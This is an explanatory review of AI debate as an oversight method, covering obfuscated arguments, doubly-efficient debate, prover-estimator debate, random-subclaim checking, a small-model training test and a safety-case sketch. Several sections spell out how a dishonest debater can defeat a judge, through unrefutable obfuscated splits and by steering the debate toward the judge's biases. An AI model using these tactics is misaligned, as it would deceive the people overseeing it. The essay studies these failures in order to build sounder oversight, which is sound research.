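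A sensible Bob would contradict Alice, but a Bob who cares only about limiting his worst-case losses has no reason to. In the worst case, Alice always uses the decisive argument to support the true answer, and Bob loses every round whatever he does. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose measuring Bob by his regret, which counts only the rounds he lost but could have won. With that goal, he always contradicts Alice when it can matter, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the series is.

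Their second example shows that even this goal may not be enough. Most questions have a known answer, but Alice can defend it only by guessing a random bit, so she loses half of these debates however well she plays. One special question has an unknown answer, which the judge reveals whenever the question comes up. Cooperating debaters remember the answer after the judge first reveals it, so they make at most one mistake. Opposed debaters can get half of the answers wrong if the special question keeps coming up. Alice can't guarantee losing fewer than half of her debates overall, so she still meets the best possible guarantee if she tosses a coin on the special question every time.

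This example shows that playing as well as possible in the worst case doesn't guarantee learning the truth. It doesn't show that training rewards falsehood, because a real model would probably stop giving an answer that had just lost. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training debaters to cooperate. But their cooperating debaters both try to minimise mistakes, and developers can't reward that without knowing the true answers. Without those answers, they can only reward debaters based on the judge's verdict, and two debaters who share a reward for pleasing the judge would have no reason to expose each other.

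Wrong verdicts hurt both kinds of debater. Suppose the best learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k verdicts are wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that in some cases even cooperating debaters must make a number of mistakes proportional to kd. They also give a strategy that averages at most 16kd mistakes. With d = 10 and k = 20, the number of mistakes can be on the order of 200. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt apart from occasional errors, the comparable number would be a few dozen. Debaters make more mistakes because they have no other information to help them spot a false verdict.

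Yet the proposer trained by Wells and colleagues kept improving even though its judge rejected many correct solutions. The theorem describes the worst case, in which the judge's errors do the most damage. If the errors affect correct and incorrect solutions about equally, the correct ones still get a higher average reward, so training can still favor them. Training a critic makes damaging errors more likely, because the critic is rewarded for finding where the judge goes wrong.

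## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

The judges in those experiments were easy to fool, but even a judge who never makes a mistake can reward a dishonest debater, because the judge rules only on what the debaters bring up, and the honest debater may be unable to find the lie. This problem is clearest in recursive debate, where the challenger must choose which of the defender's subclaims to dispute.

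### Following a lie to a single number

The method works well when the challenger can tell which subclaim is false. Take the task that Irving and colleagues used, counting primes, and suppose Alice says there are 19 primes below 64. There are really 18. She has to split each disputed count into two that add up to it:

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
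|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 in 0–31, 8 in 32–63 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 in 32–47, 4 in 48–63 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 2 in 48–55, 2 in 56–63 | 48–55 |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 48–51, 1 in 52–55 | 48–51 |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 | 0 in 48–49, 1 in 50–51 | 50–51 |
| 50–51 | 1 | 0 | 50 is not prime, 51 is | 51 |

The judge checks the additions and one number, 51. Alice loses because 51 is 3 × 17, not a prime. She could have hidden the extra prime somewhere else, but she couldn't get rid of it, because her two counts always had to add up to a false total.

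Bob chose correctly each time because he knew the true count in both halves. Below 64, he can simply count. For 2²⁰⁰ numbers, the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which neither Bob nor Alice could perform on any real computer. Nobody should expect a debate to produce an answer that neither debater knows. An obfuscated argument is more troubling because the honest debater can know the right answer and still lose.

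### Cheap to make, infeasible to refute

The standard example, from Barnes and Christiano (2020), is also about primes. Let x be the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is composite without revealing its factors. If Alice claims that x is prime, both debaters can run the test and know she is wrong.

To argue that x is prime, Alice points out that a composite x would have a factor no larger than its square root. She picks a number m in that range and claims that x has no factor from 2 up to m, and none from m up to the square root. One of these two claims is false, and Bob has to say which. He can only guess, because Alice chose m so that the factor seems equally likely to be on either side. She splits whichever interval he disputes in the same way. Once Bob guesses wrong, everything Alice says about the remaining intervals is true,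 so she wins when the judge checks the last number.

If Bob could reliably choose the correct half, he could factor x by halving the range about a thousand times. Nobody knows an efficient way to factor numbers like x on an ordinary computer, and the widely used RSA encryption system depends on this being infeasible.

Bob's role is therefore harder than Alice's. Alice only has to write down dividing points, which takes almost no computation. To beat her reliably, Bob has to solve a problem with no known efficient solution. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, but she doesn't need to find it. Making both debaters somewhat more capable wouldn't change this.

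Formal logic gives a more general recipe. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that both debaters think has an even chance of being true. She then asserts A and that A implies F. If A is false, the first assertion is false. If A is true, the second is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. So exactly one assertion is false, and neither debater knows which. Alice can defend each assertion with a similar trick, which gives four claims with one false among them, then eight, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each is about 99.9% likely to be true.

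### Obfuscated arguments between people

Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem in their physics debates. By then, their rules required a dishonest debater to make definite claims and keep to one meaning for each. But under those rules, an argument also counted as sound if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, as Barnes and colleagues had noted earlier that year. A dishonest debater could exploit this by making a flawed argument that was too big for either side to search.

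Irving and others had already pointed out that perfect play might require too much computation. The team then found that people could deliberately create situations where it does, in ordinary language, and apparently for every physics question the team was studying. The debater picks a subclaim that would support the wrong answer, sounds like something an honest physicist might say, and has about an even chance of being true. After doing this enough times, the debater either is defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that the wrong answer follows easily.

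Reversing the rule, so that a long argument fails unless its defender can show that it has no flaw, could defeat honest arguments too, because they can also be long and fragile. For some of their questions, Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of the honest argument and already had about 30 claims. The debaters hardly disagreed on the individual claims. In the widest disagreement, one called a claim almost certain and the other gave it 96%. If an argument needs 30 independent claims to be true, and each has a 99% chance, the whole argument has a 74% chance of being right. At 96% each, it has a 29% chance, and a judge who isn't a physicist can't be expected to tell 96% from 99%.

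A debate about an honest argument looks to the judge like a debate about an obfuscated one. In both, one debater presents a long argument, and the other says that it must contain a mistake but can't say where. The steps the judge checks are all correct if the argument is honest and almost all correct if it is obfuscated.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think the factoring argument would defeat a real debate. Bob could explain that factors are hard to find, so his failure to find one proves little, whereas a mistake in the short proof behind the primality test would be easier to spot. The honest debater had no such explanation for the physics arguments. An expert may sense that an approach is suspicious after solving hundreds of similar problems, but that sense is hard to turn into an argument for a layperson.

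The evidence is limited, because Barnes and Christiano published examples rather than win rates and said in the discussion of their post that they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The examples do show that obfuscation can occur outside cryptography. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate, take them as a sign that some debates will naturally drift towards obfuscation. This goes beyond what the examples show, since the people in these debates were trying to break the rules and a model in training would have to discover the strategy by itself.

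Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for problems in MA, where the whole argument is short enough to write down, and not for all of PSPACE. In practice, a judge could rely on an argument if it was small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. Prover-estimator debate later built on the second possibility.

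### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids obfuscation by requiring a complete argument. The debaters start with an agreed procedure, which may be a plan in ordinary language and may include steps that require human judgment. Alice claims that the procedure's answer is yes, and Bob disputes this. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs little more computation than the procedure itself, and the judge needs far less than the procedure.

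The simplest versions assume that people always give the same answer to the same question. In the version with cross-examination, Alice writes out the entire run and Bob points to a wrong step. In the other, Alice states what the procedure's memory would contain halfway through the run, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they keep halving it until one step is left for the judge.

The halving version resembles the factoring debate, except that Bob can find out which of Alice's subclaims are false. In each subclaim, Alice claims that the procedure, started from one state and run for a given number of steps, ends in another state. Bob can test that by running the procedure. In the factoring debate, he has no comparable procedure to run to find out whether an interval contains a factor of x.

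If the agreed procedure is the Miller–Rabin test, Alice has to write out the test on x. To finish with the answer "prime" she must get some of the arithmetic wrong, and Bob finds the error by doing the same arithmetic. In another version, Alice supplies her own argument and the agreed procedure checks it line by line. She could try the argument from intervals there, but she would need to justify "no factor between these two numbers", and a complete justification would have to cover more numbers than she could ever write down.

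The honest side's work stays polynomial even against a liar with unlimited computing power, because the mistake must appear in a record of limited length, where each step depends on only a few earlier entries. A stronger liar can choose a cleverer place for the mistake, but Bob's work still depends on the length of the record, regardless of how much computation the liar used.

The classical theorems about checking a powerful but untrusted machine don't provide this. They require an exact mathematical description of every step, and they can fail when some steps rely on an outside source that the checker can only query, such as human judgment. Competition between two debaters avoids this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since extended single-prover doubly-efficient methods to computations that rely on an outside source.

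### When human judgments vary

Real people disagree, and the same person may answer differently on another day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep randomised trials that measure exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse what remains. People can disagree about which flaws are clear enough to exclude a study.

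Letting Alice choose any plausible answer would be dangerous. Suppose there are 40 studies, and a quarter of people would see a clear flaw in any given one. Alice could exclude exactly the ten studies that contradict her conclusion, and no single exclusion would look strange. In 2018, Irving and colleagues described the same weakness in simulations, where a dishonest debater could choose the random events so that every step was plausible but the outcome was extremely improbable.

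The 2023 protocol therefore takes the choice away from her:

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that the answer is yes. For one study, she might say there is a 75% chance that a person would call it flawed.
2. Copies of the two debaters each supply a number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's number.
3. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the answer is yes. An honest debater picks a number at random, which makes the result random whatever the other one picks.
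4. Bob can stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability. The judge then puts the question to people many times, and Alice loses if the share who say yes is too far from what she stated.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last step gives the verdict.

Small errors in Alice's probabilities can still add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this with a number K, which measures how sensitive the procedure is. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result may change by at most K percentage points. Some procedures are very sensitive. For example, if a result requires all of 1,000 judgments to be yes, lowering the probability of each yes from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability of the result to about 37%.

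The theorems give these bounds, leaving out constant factors. T is the number of steps in the procedure, S is the memory it uses, and ℓ is the length of a question put to a person.

| Version | Honest debater's work | Judge's own work | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, halving | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Fixed answers, full record | T log T | ℓ log T | Constant |
| Varying answers | K² T log T | K² + ℓ log T | K² |

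In the last version, if the procedure would output yes at least two thirds of the time, an honest Alice has at least a 60% chance of beating any opponent. If it would output yes at most a third of the time, a dishonest Alice has at most a 40% chance of beating an honest Bob. Repeating the debate independently 101 times and taking the majority verdict raises a 60% chance of the right verdict to about 98%.

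If K stays fixed, the number of human judgments doesn't grow with T, so a review of 10,000 studies could need no more judgments than a review of 100. But the judge has to detect very small errors, which makes the constant in the proof very large. Even when K is 1, the formula requires about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. A practical version could accept rougher estimates, or use a model trained to predict people's answers. The dependence on K is harder to avoid. K can be as large as T, and the protocol saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of T, which is 100 for a procedure of 10,000 steps.

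The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately and that human judgments are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are mistaken about some of the questions.

### The price of a complete record

Alice has to produce an argument in which a person could judge every step, even though the judge will look at only one. In software, according to the 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance.

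Such a record may be far longer than the reasoning the AI system used. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up to the 2023 paper, considers a model that has learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data. The model can apply the rule in moments, but justifying it to a person might mean going through a body of evidence as large as the training data. The post argues that the human version should be only polynomially longer, because human judgment is itself a computation, but a polynomial increase can still make it a million times longer.

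Recursive debate was meant to avoid having to explain every step of an AI system's reasoning. Suppose the reasoning has 1,000 steps, and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000, so the full record has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice would write her 1,000 steps, Bob would dispute one, and she would explain only that one, for a total of 2,000. But this works only if Bob knows which step to dispute. If Alice fills in answers that neither of them can work out, and one is wrong, Bob may have to ask for all 1,000 explanations, which brings the total back to a million steps.

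In the follow-up post, Bob tries to expose such bluffing by making up a similar problem whose answer he already knows. In the factoring debate, he multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor. If she can't answer, she probably couldn't have known that the intervals for x were empty. This only works if Bob can produce problems that look just like the real one and whose answers he knows. He can do so for factoring, but the post gives examples from cryptography where it is infeasible. A reader also pointed out in the comments that Alice could just say "I don't know", and the reply was that nobody yet knew how to make this protocol work.

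### How little the judge needs to read

Doubly-efficient debate limits the work of both sides, whereas *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al., February 2026) covers only how much the judge has to read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, across the question and the debate, to be sure of reaching the right verdict.

Suppose a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, with each gate combining two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If her final answer is wrong, some output doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob names that gate. The judge reads Bob's message, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the gate's output and two inputs, which take three more. For a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits in total.

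For harder questions, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate, then apply the same trick to the judge's evaluation of it. This keeps the amount the judge reads logarithmic in the question's length n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a logarithmic bound holds for exactly the problems that debate can decide efficiently. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with extra advice that depends only on the question's length.

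No judge can do much better. A judge who reads k bits, using the earlier ones to choose the later ones, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different places in the text, so if the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, k must be at least log₂ n. Letting the judge choose bits at random lowers this minimum by at most about three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the total at around 20 bits for a million-bit question, but that is close to the minimum. Their method needs 43 bits if evaluating the debate takes a circuit of a trillion gates.

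A human judgment also takes much more work than recording one bit. Someone deciding whether a caffeine study is flawed must read the study, even if they only answer yes or no.

The result doesn't remove the problem of obfuscated arguments, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It measures how much the judge reads, but not how much work the debaters must do to choose their statements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. In the factoring debate, the judge already reads very little, just some dividing points and one division at the end. Bob loses because he doesn't know which interval to dispute.

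## Prover-estimator debate

Bob lost the factoring debate because the rules required him to name the false interval. Prover-estimator debate drops that requirement. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits it into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then has to say which of his estimates is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. If she doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't do this reliably, so an obfuscated argument gains her almost nothing.

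Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob's job to reviewing code. A reviewer may not be able to find the bug in a long program, but can often tell from its structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If the program works, Alice can supply the tests. But if it is so tangled that she can't find its bugs herself, she can't show that Bob's low estimates are unreasonable.

### The rules

Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps college students learn, and everyone agrees that the answer is yes if more than half of 60 relevant studies support it. The debate goes as follows:

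1. Alice answers yes or no.
2. Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes.
3. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims, here one for each study.
4. Bob gives a joint forecast for all the subclaims, so his estimate for one can depend on how the others turn out.
5. The system makes a random draw from Bob's forecast, which marks each subclaim true or false. It applies the agreed rule to these marks to get a yes or no for the claim, and compares the result with Bob's earlier estimate.
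6. Alice picks one subclaim. Steps 3 to 5 repeat with that subclaim and Bob's estimate for it.
7. After d splits, Alice says once more in which direction Bob is wrong, and the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true.

Before the judge decides, the system asks Alice for the relevant facts without showing her the debate, so she can't adjust her answers to suit her argument.

The rounds count down from d to 0, and the judge rules in round 0. Alice's reward in round k is

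aₖ (mₖ − pₖ) / ρᵏ

where pₖ is Bob's estimate for the current claim, and mₖ is 1 if the draw gives yes and 0 if it gives no. In round 0, mₖ is the judge's answer. The number aₖ is 1 if Alice says "too low", −1 if she says "too high" and 0 if she says "about right". Developers choose ρ, which is at least 1 and sets how much more each round counts than the one before. Alice also receives 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ at the start if a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer. The game is zero-sum.

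Suppose Bob says 20% and Alice says this is too low. Ignoring the division by ρᵏ, she gains 0.8 if the draw gives yes and loses 0.2 if it gives no. She comes out ahead on average only if Bob's forecast gives yes more than 20% of the time, which would contradict his estimate.

### When nobody knows which subclaim is false

Suppose Alice starts the factoring debate by splitting the possible factors of the composite number x into ten intervals and claiming that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the primality test, so he puts the probability that x is prime at 0. He also knows that exactly one interval contains a factor, but not which one.

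Bob's best strategy is to pick one interval at random and forecast that its subclaim is false. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, and every draw gives the answer "not prime", which agrees with his estimate of 0. The joint forecast matters because if Bob treated the ten subclaims as independent, each with a 90% chance, all ten would come up true in 35% of draws, and Alice could profit by saying that 0 was too low.

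She now has to pick an interval and say how Bob is wrong about it. Nine times out of ten the interval is really empty, and his 90% is too low by 0.1. One time out of ten it contains the factor, and his 90% is too high by 0.9. If she always says "too low", her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also gains her nothing on average. She can profit only by knowing more than Bob about where the factor is.

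With q subclaims, Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false, so his estimate for the one Alice picks is probably off by only 1/q. If Alice splits that subclaim in the same way, his next error is probably about 1/q². Under the old rules, he would have lost this debate in the first round nine times out of ten.

### Stability

A dishonest debater can also use the same forecast. Suppose Alice gives a correct proof with 20 steps, and Bob claims that one unknown step is wrong. He can then consistently give each step a 95% chance of being right and say that the conclusion is certainly false. His estimate for the conclusion is completely wrong, but Alice can't find a step on which he is off by more than five percentage points.

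Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this weakness with the number ρ, which limits how much small errors about the subclaims can grow when they combine into an error about the claim. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's estimate for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, his forecast gives the wrong result for the claim with a probability of at most ρε.

A chain of q steps that must all hold has ρ = q, because Bob can spread his doubt over all of them, as he did with the proof. A majority of studies is sturdier. Suppose 40 of the 60 studies support the claim. Ten of the 40 would have to fail before the majority was gone. The most damaging forecast picks ten supporting studies at random and marks them all false together. If Bob does this in 20% of draws, each supporting study comes up false in

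20% × 10/40 = 5%

of draws. Errors of five points about the studies have become an error of 20 points about the claim, so ρ = 4. Other arguments work out as follows:

| Argument | How many subclaims must fail to reverse it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 60 studies support the claim | 30 of 60 | 2 |
| 40 of 60 studies support the claim | 10 of 40 | 4 |
| A proof with 20 necessary steps | 1 of 20 | 20 |
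| 31 of 60 studies support the claim | 1 of 31 | 31 |

This definition dates from July 2026. The 2025 version defined stability wrongly, and its main theorem did not hold as stated. The earlier definition required ρ to be below 1, so that an error about a claim was always smaller than the largest error about its subclaims. It also left out errors that occur together, because it considered only forecasts in which Bob's estimate for each subclaim stayed close to the truth whatever had happened to the others. If Bob marks all 60 studies false in 5% of draws, he is off by five percentage points on each study and on the claim. No rule whose result depends on its subclaims can do better, so ρ can never be below 1.

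Older summaries can therefore be misleading. For example, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the old condition, under which a proof with many necessary steps could never qualify. The corrected protocol allows such a proof if developers set ρ high enough, but the debate then requires much more compute.

### Why later rounds count more

Each round's reward is ρ times the previous round's because Bob can make a large error smaller by spreading it over subclaims. Suppose ρ = 4, there are two splits, and the right answer is yes. Bob puts the chance of yes at 20%, so he is off by 0.8. Alice says his estimate is too low.

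If Bob now gives an honest forecast for the studies, it contradicts his 20% estimate, and he is penalized for the full error of 0.8. If he keeps lying, he must be off by at least 0.2 on some study, and Alice picks that study. He can lie again when she splits it into parts, but he must then be off by at least 0.05 on some part, and the judge settles that part.

| When Bob's lie is exposed | His error by then | Weight of the round | Alice's average reward |
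|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | 0.8 | 1/16 | 0.05 |
| Round 1 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.05 |
| Round 0, by the judge | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

Bob gains nothing by putting off the truth. He would gain if every round had the same weight, because he could then lose 0.05 at the end instead of 0.8 at the beginning. His first lie did make Alice less likely to receive the starting reward of 1/64, but that was worth only 0.8/64 = 0.0125 to him, which is less than he loses.

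A correct but fragile argument breaks this balance. If each of Alice's splits were a chain of 20 necessary steps and ρ were still 4, Bob could shrink his error from 0.8 to 0.04 and then to 0.002. Alice's average reward, including the starting reward, would be about 0.005, a third of what she would get if Bob told the truth.

### What the theorems guarantee

Completeness requires that Alice knows the right answer to every subclaim she creates and that all her splits are ρ-stable. An honest Alice then averages at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, however powerful.

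Soundness requires neither condition. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average reward to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is an error that Bob can reduce by using more computation. With ρ = 4 and two splits, an honest Alice earns at least 1/64, or about 0.0156. An Alice who is right on 70% of questions earns at most about 0.0109 plus η. Honesty pays better as long as η is below the difference, about 0.0047.

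A dishonest Alice can't gain from an unstable argument, but an honest Alice may not be rewarded for one either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not for safety.

The bound would also let developers estimate Alice's accuracy from her reward. If she averages 0.014 against a Bob who plays nearly as well as possible, she must be right on roughly 90% of questions. Developers could not do this in the training experiments with a proposer and a critic, because the reward kept rising after the solutions had stopped improving. The estimate also fails in prover-estimator debate if Bob plays badly, because Alice can then earn rewards without being right.

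The bound and the estimate both apply to averages over many questions. On a single question, Bob may be badly wrong and Alice may earn a large reward for a false answer.

### How Bob finds his estimates

Bob only needs estimates whose errors Alice can't exploit, even for subclaims whose truth neither debater can work out. Theorists call such estimates indistinguishable from the truth, meaning Alice can't tell on average whether a set of answers came from Bob's forecast or from reality.

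In the soundness proof, Bob constructs these estimates from Alice's own strategy. He starts by treating every combination of true and false subclaims as equally likely. If Alice tends to say "too low" about large studies and is right more often than not, Bob can run her strategy himself, see where she would say it, and raise those estimates until she no longer gains from the habit. If another habit still gains her more than a small amount δ on average, he corrects for that too. The proof uses online gradient descent, a standard method, to show that Bob needs only finitely many corrections. Their number grows in proportion to 2^q/δ².

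A more capable Alice therefore gives Bob better material, which keeps the two sides' work comparable even when the subclaims are intractable.

Nobody could carry out the construction, though, because each correction depends on how often Alice is right, and measuring that requires the true answers. The proof establishes that a suitable Bob exists and bounds his size, but training would have to find him another way.

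Bob also needs access to everything Alice knows. A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that in the theory, both have the same abilities, as when they are copies of one model, and that Alice shouldn't be able to hide things if Bob can also see her thoughts or context. If Alice is a different or stronger model, she may be able to lead the debate in ways Bob can't defend against. The protocol may therefore need something like the shared activations proposed in 2018.

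### The cost in computation and in lost arguments

Bob's forecast covers every combination of true and false subclaims, and each added subclaim doubles the number of combinations. In the corrected proof, each added subclaim multiplies the limit on his work by eight. He could manage five subclaims but not 60, so Alice would have to group the caffeine studies and argue in several stages.

The limit on Bob's work also grows with depth. It scales as 1/η², and the error η has to be smaller than the honest reward, which shrinks by a factor of ρ with every split. The limit therefore grows roughly as ρ²ᵈ, while checking every branch of the argument takes about qᵈ steps. In a deep debate, the proof guarantees that Bob does less work than checking every branch only if q is larger than ρ². With ρ = 4, each split would need more than 16 subclaims, and the factor that depends on q would then exceed two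 quadrillion. These limits come from a proof, and a trained estimator might do well with far less work, but they don't show that the protocol is practical.

The bigger dispute is about the honest arguments that the protocol gives up. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Beth Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, praised the mathematics but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of the problem. She had asked how to tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one. A judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and a protocol that penalises fragile arguments does something similar. Barnes said the protocol did not solve her original examples.

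She thought truthful debaters might usually be able to find a sturdier argument, and that the honest side in her physics debates might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau of UK AISI suggested testing this with debates about whether a textbook proof uses a particular theorem, where only the debaters can see the proof. Arguments about what makes a proof natural depend on mathematical taste, and Pfau was unsure what would count as independent evidence there.

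The 2025 version included a theorem that an argument is stable if each human judgment has enough independent evidence, because a majority vote can be right despite a few mistakes. That theorem used the old definition of stability, so it doesn't automatically hold under the new one. Independence is also hard to confirm. If most of the 60 caffeine studies reused one flawed survey, the vote would seem reliable and still be wrong. Nothing in the protocol detects this, which makes the protocol less useful and, once developers rely on such votes, also less safe.

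Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked about judges who tend to believe claims that sound positive. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so she can steer the debate to exploit that bias. Bob then loses whether he disagrees with the judge or predicts the judge's inconsistent answers, which makes him contradict himself. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue and said other protocols might tolerate some kinds of it.

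### Why Alice leads and Bob follows

Bob's winning strategy is built from Alice's, so it may stop working when she changes hers. An honest Alice's strategy, however, earns its reward against every Bob. Game theorists describe this situation with a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a strategy and the follower sees it and gives the best reply. The leader chooses the strategy that does best once the follower has replied.

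Here Alice is the leader. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that she is wrong on fewer than 5% of questions if stability and her knowledge each fail on at most 1% of questions, η is at most 1% of an honest Alice's reward, and each player falls short of its best possible play by at most 1% of that reward.

Their main advice for training is therefore to update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against a Bob who has caught up with her latest strategy. Otherwise, training could reward her for a trick that Bob would soon stop falling for. In contrast, Kenton and colleagues trained the proposer and critic about equally in their experiments.

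A language model's estimates could come from the probability it assigns to the word "true" after reading a claim, or from how often it says "true" when asked repeatedly.

### Checking a random subclaim

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of stable arguments that needs no estimates. They noticed that stability is the same thing as fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that theorists use to study how much of an input an algorithm must read. The mathematics of that quantity also gives Bob a good way to choose a subclaim:

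1. Alice splits the claim and says whether each subclaim is true.
2. Bob calculates ρ for the split. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that he gets from the same calculation.
4. They repeat this until the judge can check the chosen subclaim. Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

In the caffeine debate, Alice might say that 40 of the 60 studies support the claim. If the claim is false, at least ten of those 40 don't support it. Bob picks one of the 40 at random and has at least a 10/40 = 1/4 chance of finding one that doesn't. If Alice says that only 31 studies support the claim, being wrong about a single study could make her conclusion false, and Bob would have to check all 31. He objects that the argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

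Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of following the falsehood at each split, so he has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of exposing it in a debate with d splits. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the chance is 1 in 64. Repeating the debate about 300 times would catch a false answer 99% of the time, whereas the full tree has 60³ = 216,000 subclaims at the bottom.

This improves on prover-estimator debate because the guarantee covers each individual question, not just the average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters (the best choice whatever the other does), so Bob's strategy no longer has to track Alice's. He needs to understand only how her argument fits together. The number of debates also doesn't grow exponentially with the number of subclaims.

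However, a single debate still gives little evidence of whether Alice is honest. In the example, an honest Alice wins every debate, while a lying Alice can win up to 63 out of 64, so a model in training would rarely get a different result for lying.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better under their assumptions. No matter how a checker chooses which subclaims to check, there may be a false version of the argument that differs from the true one only where the checker is unlikely to look. To be right 90% of the time, the checker needs at least 0.8ρᵈ human judgments, or 52 in the example. The proof assumes that all the final questions are different and that the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask for it.

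Prover-estimator debate doesn't make the argument from intervals work either. If Alice splits the possible factors of x into many intervals at once, the split is too sensitive and she loses. If she splits them in two each time, ρ is only 2, but reaching a single number takes about a thousand splits, and Bob's chance of following the factor through all of them is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Developers could never run enough debates to rely on such an argument, so they would have to forbid it by limiting the depth of arguments.

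An opponent who knows which subclaim is false can challenge it directly, as Bob did when he counted primes below 64. The new protocol doesn't use such knowledge, although Bob may well have some if he runs on the same model as Alice. Li and colleagues leave open whether another protocol could use it to get past their limit. They also consider looking inside human judgment instead of only querying it, but think the known mathematical methods would require something close to reading its code.

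### A test with small language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, ran what they describe as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a collection of long reading passages. Separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, played the prover and the estimator, and stronger commercial models replaced the human judge. Following the theory, Guan and Hou updated the estimator every iteration and the prover every fifth iteration.

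Neither the prover nor the estimator learned reliably. In runs of up to 100 iterations, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. The 8-billion-parameter version took four days to train for 120 iterations.

In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were mostly irrelevant to the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the passage. The two problems make each other worse, because the estimator learns nothing about the original question from a judge's answer about an irrelevant subclaim.

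Guan and Hou correctly conclude that good incentives at equilibrium don't guarantee that training will reach that equilibrium. But their experiment is weak evidence that the protocol's incentives are at fault. A standard measure of how far the prover had moved from its starting point stayed almost flat, so training had barely changed the prover, and it is unlikely to have learned to exploit the rules.

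The setup also differed from the theory. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on the judge's answers to individual subclaims, whereas in the protocol the judge answers only the last subclaim and the estimator's reward is whatever the prover loses. The judge was also much more capable than the debaters, while debate is meant for judges who are less capable. Guan and Hou acknowledge that their debates were shallow and included no obfuscated arguments, which are the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

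They recommend building up to the full game in stages. Developers would first make sure that the judge's answers are consistent and that the prover's subclaims are relevant, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate. After that, they would train the prover and estimator against each other, introducing arguments with hidden flaws last.

### What a safety case still needs

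Even a well-trained prover would be only part of an argument that an AI system is safe to use. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI sketched a safety case that relies on prover-estimator debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system won't cause unacceptable harm in a particular setting. In their example, an AI company uses a model for its own research. The model works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper.

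The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game.
2. In such an equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers at most a small share of the time.
3. That share doesn't rise once the company starts using the model.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

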